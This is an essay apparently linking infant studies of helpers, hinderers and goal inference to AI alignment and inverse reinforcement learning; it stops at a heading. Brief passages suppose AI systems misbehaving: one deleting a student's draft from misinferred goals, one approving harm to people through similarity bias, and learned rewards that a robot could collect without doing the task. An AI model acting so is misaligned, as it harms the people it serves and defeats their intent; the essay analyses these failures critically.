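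In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues tested whether infants expect efficient action. They showed 12-month-olds a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then removed the barrier and showed two endings. In one, the small circle went straight to the large one, which the infants had never seen it do. In the other, it jumped as before, though nothing was in the way. The infants looked longer at the jump, although a viewer that had learned only how this circle moves should have found the straight path more surprising. Infants who had first seen the same jumps with the barrier out of the way did not look longer at either ending.

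In 2017, Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke extended the finding to infants as young as six months, in three experiments with 60 infants. The infants expected an agent that met a new obstacle to take the path requiring the least effort, even when that path was curved and even when the agent had wasted effort earlier. This fits with Stojnić and colleagues' finding that 11-month-olds did not clearly distinguish habitually inefficient agents from efficient ones. Infants seem to assume that every new agent will act efficiently and to give up that assumption slowly, as expected of a strong prior.

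Woodward's and Gergely's classic effects have both replicated reasonably well, including in both of Stojnić and colleagues' experiments. By 2022, psychologists had run at least 76 studies, with 1,899 infants in total, on how infants aged 3 to 12 months look at objects and agents. Unexpected events typically have a modest effect, about as large as that of events that only look new. Woodward's and Gergely's designs guard against confusing the two because the surprising ending repeats a movement the infant has already seen many times. Still, nobody seems to have repeated either display with hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories, and that kind of test has weakened the evidence that infants prefer helpers to hinderers.

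An expectation that infants have at six months doesn't have to be inborn. Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave 3-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, mittens that stuck to toys. After a few minutes of practice, the infants responded to Woodward's display as older infants do, but infants who watched the display before practicing did not. Psychologists who doubt core knowledge can read this result as evidence that infants learn what reaching is for from their own reaching.

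Defenders of core knowledge can answer that a few minutes with a mitten could hardly teach an infant the concept of a goal, and might only help it apply one it already had. In 2019 Liu, Neon Brooks and Spelke tested 152 three-month-olds without giving them any such practice. When a person's touch made an object change, the infants looked longer if the reach had taken a needlessly long path. The effect disappeared when a short gap in space and time separated the hand's movement from the change, and it did not clearly appear when the person just picked the object up. So infants have some expectation of efficiency before they can reach, although it is narrower than an adult's. But three-month-olds have already watched people a lot, and this experiment can't rule out that they learned the expectation that way.

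### The hill study and the bouncing climber

In Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom's 2007 study, infants watched the climber, the helper and the hinderer, and then 14 of 16 10-month-olds and all 12 of the 6-month-olds reached for the helper. When the same shapes pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, infants had no preference. In a further comparison, seven of eight infants at each age preferred the helper to a neutral character that had neither helped nor hindered, and seven of eight preferred the neutral character to the hinderer. Infants seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering.

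In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. In the original show the climber bounced when it got to the top, and infants might like bouncing and whichever character appears with it. When Scarf and colleagues had the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, infants tended to choose the hinderer.

Hamlin replied by testing whether the bouncing or a social cue, the climber's gaze, explained infants' preference. In Scarf's version, the climber's eyes had not stayed fixed on the summit, so infants might not have understood that it was trying to get there. When the eyes were fixed uphill and there was no bouncing, infants between 6 and 11 months again preferred the helper. This answers the objection, but it makes the effect look fragile, because infants apparently need the climber's eyes to point uphill, while adults see helping and hindering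 even in shapes with no eyes.

Other laboratories had mixed success. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to repeat a related result, in which 75% of 9-month-olds chose the puppet that helped another open a box with a toy inside. A different team of experimenters ran each attempt, and neither reproduced the preference. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) showed the hill scene as a 3D animation to infants of 14 to 16 months. Although Hamlin had given the researchers detailed advice on procedure, only 16 of the 32 infants chose the helper.

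In *Infants’ Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, Margoni and Surian combined published and unpublished studies and estimated that about two in three infants choose the agent that helps, comforts or shares fairly. An updated analysis, *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, covers 181 effects and 4,036 infants up to 32 months old, and includes the failed replications. Its estimate is almost the same, at 64% (95% confidence interval 61% to 68%), but the studies with larger samples reported smaller effects.

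That pattern would appear if small studies were more likely to be published when they happened to succeed. In a study of 16 infants, a preference for the helper is statistically significant by the usual test only if at least 13 (81%) choose the helper. If the true rate is 60%, about one such study in 15 will find a significant preference for the helper, and each of those will report a rate of at least 81%. If researchers published only those studies, the average across the literature would greatly overstate the preference. The remedy is a large study whose researchers commit in advance to reporting the result.

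### ManyBabies 4

ManyBabies is a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment and pool the data. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen et al., 2024) reports its fourth project, a standardized, preregistered version of the hill study. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and the analysis included 567 of them. Some infants saw the social version with a climber, while others saw a non-social control in which the two characters pushed an inanimate object up or down. If infants care about helping, they should prefer the upward pusher in the social version and have no preference in the control.

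In the social version, 49.34% of infants chose the helper, and in the control, 55.85% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other. The social figure was slightly lower than the control figure, although it should be higher if the theory is right.

This was a precise test by the standards of the field. If about half the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error on its result is roughly six percentage points either way. The true rate for this display could plausibly be 45% or 55%, but it is unlikely to be 64%, and certainly not the 93% of the original study. The biggest weakness is that about 44% of the infants tested were excluded from the analysis. This could hide a real preference only if the excluded infants were the ones who understood the show, which seems unlikely. Inexperience with the method is also an unlikely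 explanation for the result, because Hamlin co-wrote the study. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the effect in the hill scene is "weaker, absent, and/or develops later than previously estimated".

Experimenters usually repeat a show until the infant habituates, meaning that its attention drops below a set level, which suggests that it has taken in the events. The original article reported that infants who habituated were more likely to choose the helper or the upward pusher than those who did not (53.29% against 49.21%). Someone could have argued from this difference that infants do prefer helpers once they have followed the events.

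Lucca, Yuen and Wang (2025), in *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”*, withdrew the reported effect of habituation but left the other results standing. Because of how the analysis coded the two versions of the show, the reported effect applied only to the non-social control, and there was no reliable effect across the two versions. The corrected figures suggest that habituated infants in the social version were slightly less inclined to choose the helper, but the data are too weak to support any conclusion.

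### Displays other than the hill

The hill scene may be a poor test of whether infants prefer helpers. In another scene, a puppet drops its ball, and one character gives it back while another runs off with it. Margoni and Surian found that the size of the preference depended on the type of event, and Woo and colleagues chose the ball scene because it had produced larger effects than the box scene. Woo and colleagues showed prerecorded puppet shows over video calls to 24 infants aged 11 months. The helper and hinderer, both rabbits, then appeared side by side while a voice asked "Who do you like?", and the researchers timed how long the infant looked at each. Infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6 seconds, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

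This result is clear, but it comes from a small sample. It also measures something different from the hill study, because an infant may look at a character without wanting it. The preference was weaker in a second experiment, in which one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other was always consistent. There, 27 of 48 infants looked more at the rabbit that had helped more often, which is close to chance. The planned analysis of raw looking times still found a preference, but the share of looking time each rabbit received did not clearly differ from half. When the opposite act came first, 35 of 69 infants looked more at the more helpful rabbit, and no analysis found a preference.

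An ideal observer could easily judge such a mixed record. With the probabilities in the earlier example of inverse planning, four pushes up and one push down give "helper" a probability of about 0.81, whatever the order of the pushes. Infants may instead rely on how someone first behaves. A related finding about goals suggests this: 14-month-olds attribute a goal to a person who reaches inconsistently only if the first three reaches are for the same object. Or infants may be unable to handle any inconsistency. Woo and colleagues note that even 4-year-olds in one experiment did not distinguish an inconsistent character from a consistent one, while older children did. This seriously limits the use of infants' judgements as a prior for AI, since nearly everyone an AI meets will have a mixed record.

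Better evidence that infants evaluate helping is that their choices can depend on what the other character wants. In one experiment, a bear tried to open one of two boxes, each with a different toy inside. Two rabbits each helped it, and the bear took the toy. The experimenters then swapped the toys. One rabbit opened the box the bear had first tried to open, and the other opened the box that now held the bear's toy. Toddlers of 15 months favoured the rabbit that gave access to the toy, whereas infants of 8 months favoured the one that opened the original box.

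Neither the bear's joy nor imitation of its movements could explain the toddlers' choice, because the bear didn't react and both rabbits did the same thing to a lid. Unlike the toddlers, the 8-month-olds seem to have rewarded help with the wrong goal, because infants that age generally don't yet understand that people open a box to get what's inside. If this is right, accurate social evaluation requires an accurate model of others' goals.

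Recordings of infants' brain activity are further, tentative evidence that infants see helpers and hinderers as different kinds of social beings. In both the box and hill scenes, a response that researchers associate with social perception was stronger for hinderers than for helpers. But there was no sign in the recordings that infants were more motivated to approach one event or avoid the other. Infants could therefore distinguish the two characters socially without having the liking that the reaching tests were designed to measure.

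### Newborns

Even a well-established preference for helpers at five months could have been learned. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) tested infants about five days old in a hospital in Catania. The newborns saw two looping animations side by side, each with two grey balls, for up to a minute at a time. In one experiment, one ball approached the other or backed away from it. In the next, one ball tried twice to climb a slope, and a second ball pushed it to the top or to the bottom. As a control, the researchers made the first ball inert and kept the second ball's movements the same.

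| Animation | Approach or helping | Avoidance or hindering | Looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance, two agents | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Same movements, first ball inert | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering, two agents | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Same movements, first ball inert | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering, preregistered repeat | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

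A five-day-old is unlikely to have learned the difference between pushing a climber up and pushing it down. Some evidence also comes from birds, whose experience researchers can control completely. Geraci and colleagues cite work in which newly hatched female chicks that had never seen anything relevant may have avoided an aggressor more than its victim.

The newborns' looking may have a simpler explanation, which is that infants like to watch things that move in agreement. A ball that pushes a climber uphill moves the way the climber was already trying to move, while one that pushes it downhill reverses the movement. The control doesn't rule this out, because an inert ball makes no attempt to climb, so there is no movement to agree with. Geraci and colleagues concede that the newborns may have responded to social alignment, one agent acting like or with another, rather than to anything moral.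 They also suggest that the visual system might detect such patterns without any reasoning about minds.

In the first experiment on helping, the preference appeared only in the first of two trials, and infants in the control condition at first looked longer at the ball being pushed down. In the repeat, the preference did not drop between trials, but there was no control because the first author had moved to another university and lost access to newborns. The balls also had no eyes, which fits poorly with Hamlin's finding that much older infants needed the climber's gaze to make sense of the hill scene.

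The newborn result comes from groups of 18 infants and, like the hill study after 2007, needs to be repeated by an independent laboratory before anyone builds much on it. In a later study, the same team (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2026) found that newborns looked longer at a pointing hand than at a fist, but only when there was an object to point at. The newborns showed no such preference for an arrow over a disc. This supports the broader claim that newborns are tuned to social events, but it does not test whether they prefer helpers.

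The dispute over core knowledge has therefore narrowed. Hardly anyone denies that very young infants attend to agents in special ways, but researchers disagree about whether this attention involves concepts, such as a goal or an act of help, or only cues from which infants later learn those concepts. Even Spelke, a strong believer in core knowledge, is among those who have suggested that infants' liking for helpers may come from a sensitivity to social alignment rather than an inborn moral judgement.

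### Liking those who harm others unlike oneself

If infants do evaluate people, they don't seem to be impartial. In a 2013 study, Hamlin, Neha Mahajan and colleagues let infants choose between graham crackers and green beans. The infants saw one puppet that shared their taste and another that preferred the other food, then watched other puppets treat these two well or badly. Across two experiments with more than 200 infants, 9- and 14-month-olds preferred characters that were nice to the puppet that shared their taste and characters that harmed the one that didn't. The effect was stronger at 14 months.

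Monica Burns and Jessica Sommerville found similar partiality in a study of fairness. White 15-month-olds watched one adult divide toys equally and another divide them unequally. The infants were more likely to choose the fair adult when the unfair one had favoured an Asian recipient than when the favoured recipient was white.

These studies rely on the same sort of choices as the hill study, so anyone who doubts their evidence of inborn prejudice should also be cautious about the hill study's evidence of inborn kindness, and vice versa. The increase with age could also mean that infants learn some of the bias, or that they get better at following a complicated show.

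The partiality might come from the same mechanism as a sense of justice. In 2011 Hamlin and colleagues reported that 8-month-olds preferred a puppet that took a ball away from a former hinderer to one that gave it back. Both results would follow if infants approve of whoever treats a liked individual well or a disliked one badly. This rule looks like approval of deserved punishment when the infant dislikes the victim for hurting somebody, and like bigotry when the infant dislikes the victim only for preferring green beans. A designer who copied the rule into a machine would get both behaviours, depending on what made the machine like or dislike someone.

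Similarity to oneself would be an especially bad basis for an AI's judgements of others. The things most like an AI are other AIs, so an AI that faithfully copied the infants' bias could approve of harm to people. If similarity meant shared opinions, it would side with users who agreed with it against those who didn't. An assistant should usually do more for its user than for a stranger, just as a parent can reasonably put their own child first, but it can do that without approving of harm to everybody else. People already worry that built-in sympathy would leave some beings out, and this bias would do so deliberately, so it doesn't seem worth copying even if it turns out to be inborn.

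### What a null result means for engineers

ManyBabies 4 weakens the argument that a judgement of helpers must be simple to build in because evolution supplies it to babies who can't yet crawl. If infants reach for the helper no more often than for the hinderer, the hill scene is no longer evidence that a young mind can make this judgement with so little experience. The evidence for infants' expectations about goals and efficiency doesn't come from that scene, so the case for a built-in planner is only slightly weaker. Its advocates can still cite infant studies, at least for the two expectations that have replicated.

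The result is much weaker evidence about whether the prior would be useful. Engineers can test directly whether a system with a built-in concept of helping learns faster or behaves better than one without it, even if they don't know whether infants are born with that concept. Lake and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend on where children get these abilities either.

A late start also does not show that people learn the judgement from others, since adult teeth come in years after birth without being learned. For example, the Sympathy Reward, one of the social drives Byrnes proposes, can respond to other people and their feelings only after the brain has formed concepts of them. It could be entirely innate and still have no effect on a 6-month-old's choice between two wooden shapes. The null result therefore doesn't refute his proposal, and the positive studies give it little support.

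The case for learning also has limits. Adults agree closely about who is helping whom, so if infants don't start with this ability, people must acquire it between infancy and adulthood. That is encouraging for a system that learns from human data, but human learners also have bodies, caregivers and quite possibly some innate drives, and the experiments don't show which of these are necessary.

A designer who still wants to build in the judgement will have to decide most of its content without evidence from infants. Even the most favourable studies leave open how to judge someone with a mixed record, and whether to credit a helper who serves the wrong goal. The experiment with the two boxes suggests starting with the ability to understand what others want. An 8-month-old that misreads what the bear wants will favour the less helpful rabbit, and a machine that misread it in the same way would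 do so too, even if it had a built-in preference for helpers.

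## Whether a built-in model of people can recover their goals

To judge which rabbit helped the bear, an observer has to know what the bear wanted, and usually it can only watch what the bear does. Inverse planning infers goals from actions by assuming that agents choose sensible ways of getting what they want. But people often misjudge how long things take, give in to temptation and act on false beliefs, and these errors follow patterns, so they don't average out as random slips would. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine cannot work out from people's behaviour both what they want and how well they pursue it without assuming something about how rational they are.

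### Behaviour that fits opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of two things. A reward function *R* represents what the person wants, and a planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer has to recover *p* and *R* from the policy π. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly. It can already predict everything the person will do, so it would learn nothing from watching longer.

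Even then, every reward function remains possible, because for any *R* there is a planner that produces π regardless of the reward it receives. In the hill example, a shape that always pushes the climber down could be any of the following.

| Planner | What the shape wants | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The climber at the bottom | A competent hinderer |
| Anti-rational: always picks the worst action for its goal | The climber at the top | An inept helper |
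| Indifferent: pushes down whatever the reward | Nothing | No motive at all |

The inept helper fits because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

The earlier example of inverse planning shows why more evidence doesn't help. With β = 1, a hinderer pushes down with probability 0.67. A helper with β = −1, which tends to choose worse actions over better ones, also pushes down with probability 0.67. Suppose an observer thinks helping and hindering equally likely, and competence 19 times as likely as this kind of ineptitude. Repeated pushes down soon rule out a competent helper. But the odds of a competent hinderer against an inept helper stay at 19 to 1 however many pushes the observer sees, because both explanations predict every push equally well.

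Helpers commonly work against their own goals because of a false belief, which is a less extreme case than a perfectly anti-rational helper. A helper who sincerely believes that the climber wants to get down will push it down every time, just as a hinderer would. Clumsiness is easier to detect because some of a clumsy helper's pushes go the right way.

In science this ambiguity is harmless. If two theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, but as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, one can use either of them to predict. A machine meant to help someone has to act on the person's goals as well as predict the person, and the explanations in the table call for opposite actions. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how large the machine's regret (the value lost compared with the best available policy) could be.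 Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

People usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work for goals. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

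1. A program that produces a planner and a reward needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, and it will produce the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce a useless explanation, such as the indifferent planner with no reward. Another is a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. These explanations are about as simple as any can be.
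3. Two minus signs turn the true explanation into its opposite. The opposite is hardly any longer, so simplicity does not distinguish what someone wants from what they dread.
4. The explanation that people would accept as reasonable is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to separate wants from mistakes, which takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

Steps 1 to 3 hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but only by already knowing that explanation.

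Step 4 is a conjecture, though Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons for it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any reasonable explanation of these prices has to separate how much of each reflects the person's wants from how much reflects the irrelevant number. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Such disagreements would be surprising if behaviour alone determined what was a want and what was an error.

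Somebody therefore has to supply an assumption about how wants lead to actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. This supports building in a model of people, but it doesn't favour any particular model. It also leaves room for learning from human data, since a language model can learn people's shared assumptions by predicting what they write about each other's motives. The designer then supplies the normative assumption by deciding to treat those judgements as correct.

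### What a wrong model costs

A machine with the wrong model of people can infer the wrong goals from their behavior. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student misjudged how long the work would take. But a machine that assumes people overvalue short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

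Every model of people will be wrong somewhere, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for the standard models, in which people act optimally or nearly so. Even when such a model is right, several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless if the machine acts in the environment where it watched the person, but in a new environment, reward functions that fit equally well can lead to quite different actions.

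The damage from an error in the model depends on which part is wrong. An error in β only rescales the inferred reward, so the machine still ranks the options correctly. An error in the discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies a reward's value for each step of waiting, can be much worse. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and describe 0.5 as very large. They prove that even the slightest error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward about that far from the truth. The same is true of errors about how actions change the world.

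An invented example shows how such a small error can matter so much. Suppose a person receives 990 on arriving at a place and pays 1,000 on leaving one step later. For someone with a discount factor of 0.99, the charge is worth 990 on arrival, so the two payments cancel and never affect that person's behaviour. For someone with a discount factor of 0.98, the charge is worth only 980, so every visit yields a profit of 10. An observer that confuses these two people will ignore something that matters to one of them. Multiplying both payments by a thousand makes the mistake a thousand times larger without changing the first person's behaviour.

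Few people's wants look like that, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic about typical cases in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also prove that, in the worst case, when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model can put the inferred reward more than halfway across the range of possibilities, measured by squared distance. But this requires a person whose quirks occur at exactly the actions the machine happened to observe.

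Hong and colleagues then rule out such people with a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c} \times (\text{error of the human model})$$

Here θ* is the true setting of the reward function, the other θ is the inferred one, and *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error halves the bound on the error in the inferred goals.

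Hong and colleagues also tested this with people. Ten players steered a lunar lander towards a landing pad, and many crashed before they had moved far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. A machine that assumed near-perfect play therefore misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic.

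Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists in practice, and that they do not establish how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. Their experiments were also easy, because the machine knew everything about the task except one number, such as the position of the landing pad. A machine that has to infer a stranger's goals has far more ways to go wrong. The two results are compatible. Better models of people will probably improve inferred goals in most cases, but nobody can guarantee it for a particular person.

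More data will not compensate for a wrong model. If a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, the error remains however many demonstrations the machine sees, according to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). People who are still learning a task cause another problem. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a learner whose average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time. In general, the learner's behaviour reveals only its preferred action in each situation, so a machine choosing between the learner's second and third choices would have to guess.

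### Learning people's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, including its biases, instead of assuming one. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around a grid with good and bad squares. Some were overconfident, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some meant to go to the best square but stopped at a lesser one on the way. Half of them also acted with random noise. They trained a neural network to imitate a planner, then searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. The scores below are the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

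| Demonstrator | Assume perfect planning | Assume noisy planning | Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Gives in to temptation | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Noisy | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Noisy and gives in to temptation | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

Assuming that the demonstrator was perfect failed badly when it was merely noisy. Most of the other biases did surprisingly little harm by themselves, perhaps because a biased demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square still shows which square is best. People seldom make their goals so obvious, so this result may not apply to them.

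The learned planner, a neural network, was less accurate than an exact algorithm, which recovered 98.1% of the reward from a perfect demonstrator. Shah and colleagues judged in 2019 that this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases, and recommended a compromise between learned and assumed models.

The same experiments confirm Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. In one version of the method, the machine knew no rewards and had to learn the planner and the goals together. When the researchers first trained its planner to imitate perfect agents, it scored about 85%. Without that initial training, the scores fell to between −4% and 3%, so the inferred goals were worthless. Yet one of the versions with worthless goals best predicted the demonstrators' actions in new grids, so a developer who judged the systems by their predictions would have chosen the wrong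 one. For perfect demonstrators, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the corresponding version with the initial training.

A later method avoids the inaccurate planner by going straight from behaviour to rewards. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network on many examples of behaviour labelled with the true reward. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network came close to the maximum score for every kind of demonstrator. It also learned from gestures. In one robotics task, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go without picking the object up. Robots that imitated the gesture made no progress, while a robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

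This method replaces a theory of how people plan with labels for each person's true rewards. Researchers know the rewards in a simulation because they choose them, but for real people somebody has to decide what each person truly wanted, a judgement that Armstrong and Mindermann say cannot be made from behaviour. The people the machine later meets must also behave like those in its training data. When the labels covered too few situations, the method sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could collect without doing the task.

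A person's bias can even help a machine infer their goals, if the machine knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever reward they prefer, so the machine learns nothing about their goals. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more, which lets the machine learn their preference.

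### When the opener does not know what is in the box

Errors about goals lead to errors in judging help and harm. In Lake and colleagues' example, one agent blocks another who is on the way to open a box that contains something harmful. If the agent being blocked doesn't know about the harm, the blocker may be helping.

When the opener approaches the harmful box, a planner that assumes people's beliefs are true wrongly infers that the opener wants what is inside, and so misclassifies the blocker as a hinderer. Effort makes the mistake worse, because if the opener climbs a high wall to reach the box, the naive utility calculus implies that they want the contents very much.

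Suppose, with invented numbers, that opening the box costs an unwitting opener 10 units of welfare but is worth 5 to one who knows the contents and wants them anyway. If *q* is the probability that the opener doesn't know, blocking is better than standing by when

$$10q > 5(1-q)$$

This is true whenever *q* is above one third. An agent that assumes people always know what they are doing sets *q* to 0 and judges every blocker to be wrong, while an agent that assumes people are always confused sets *q* to 1 and approves of much interference. The opener may walk to the box in the same way whether or not they know what they are doing. The blocker's beliefs matter too, because someone who blocks the opener out of spite, without knowing of the danger, has prevented harm by accident.

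Long-term interests raise a harder problem because a person's preferences can conflict over time. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up, some of them take the $100 immediately. Making them wait the extra day would satisfy their earlier preference at the expense of their current one. Modellers usually call the impatience a bias, which means they have favoured the earlier preference. That may often be right, but it can't be inferred from the choices alone.

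Culture can have a similar effect. If a woman turns down a better job to stay near her parents, one observer might think she is giving in to family pressure and would be better off if encouraged to leave. Another might think she is doing what she values most, and that encouraging her to leave would be pressuring her. A designer who builds in one account of rational behaviour may build in either observer's view without noticing that there was a choice.

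### Bounded planners, uncertainty and questions

Many researchers respond by building more realistic planners, which model people as discounting the future inconsistently, disliking risk, or holding false beliefs about how the world works. One such bounded planner is the MIT algorithm that assumes people plan only a few steps ahead. These models reduce the errors their designers anticipated. But a model that allows for enough biases can explain almost any behaviour as a failed attempt at almost any goal.

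A more ambitious approach treats biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. That would give a principled reason to expect some mistakes and not others. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could do this in practice, and they point out that it assumes people want to maximize their reproductive success, which they clearly don't.

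A machine can also remain uncertain about what people want, as in an assistance game, but it should be uncertain about their competence and beliefs too. If it considers many goals but only one planner, and that planner is wrong, it will become confident in a wrong goal as data accumulate. Some of the uncertainty will never go away, but the machine can often find an action that is good whichever explanation is true. In the box example, it could tell the opener what is inside. An unwitting opener who believes the warning walks away and avoids the loss of 10, while one who wants the contents still gets the 5. At even odds, a warning is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 0 for blocking and −2.5 for doing nothing.

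A machine that can warn people can also ask them what they want. Their answers are behaviour too, so the machine still needs an assumption about how answers relate to wants. People's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people who rate an AI's work may miss its faults. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a rater who approves a piece of code without noticing a security hole. A naive machine would learn that insecure code is fine. A machine that knows what the rater believed about the code can sometimes infer the right reward despite the mistaken approval. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes a simpler approach and adjusts the assumed rationality of raters separately for each response.

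Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show mathematically when observation is not enough. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among options and learns which ones tend to succeed. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time, but the user notices only half the successes. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased one for whom the option succeeds 40% of the time. No amount of data on choices alone can distinguish the two. Standard classifiers trained on thousands of simulated histories were right half the time, no better than guessing.

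A machine can sometimes learn by intervening when watching isn't enough. If it makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives that option up, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate these two types almost completely. But the test can't detect a user who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly. Biechy and colleagues also say that machines shouldn't fake outcomes for real users, and that 16 failures in a row would severely frustrate people, make them lose trust in the machine or make them give up. Asking users an honest question seems a better start, even though the machine would have to interpret their answers.

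### Norms in place of preferences

Some researchers would rather give up the idea that a machine should recover and satisfy people's preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan, first author of the Bayesian model that solved the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, and three colleagues argue for this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They think preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values cannot be traded off on a single scale. Even perfectly consistent preferences may be ones that nobody should help to satisfy. The researchers propose that an AI follow the normative standards that suit its role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate those standards.

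On the hill, this might mean a rule against pushing a stranger up or down without some sign that the stranger wants it. The machine could then object to a shape pushing others down without first deciding whether the shape is malicious or confused. Norms may also be easier to learn than private goals, because people state them openly and complain when someone breaks them.

Norms reduce the need for goal inference but don't remove it. The machine still has to recognise a sign of consent and, in the box example, decide whether the consent is informed. Norms differ between cultures as much as ideas of rationality do, and some communities have had cruel ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose negotiation as the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that somebody has to make an assumption, and negotiation gives the people affected a say in it. Negotiation could go badly if some of those people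 have little power or, like the climber, can't take part at all.

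## Whether a built-in judgement can be attached to concepts the system learns

Suppose a designer has decided what counts as hindering and wants an AI to react badly to it from the start. In Ullman and colleagues' planner this would take one line of code, because the researchers wrote the variable that separates helpers from hinderers and know where it is. In a system that forms its own concepts, the designer hasn't written such a variable. The system may well learn something like a concept of hindering, but it will be an unlabelled pattern of activity among a huge number of units, and nobody can know before training which units those will be. The grounding problem is that the designer therefore can't write in advance "react badly when someone is being hindered".

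Byrnes thinks evolution had to deal with the same problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he pictures a person's knowledge as countless unlabelled entries of the form "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". His example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) is an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks he is stupid. To be hurt, he has to understand grammar, politics and Rita, which he learned about during his life. Yet he believes the hurt comes from circuits that his genes specified. Even if the brain learns to connect the remark with the hurt, its learning algorithm needs a signal that indicates the right answer, and some circuit has to produce that signal without understanding politics.

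### Turner's argument about the genome

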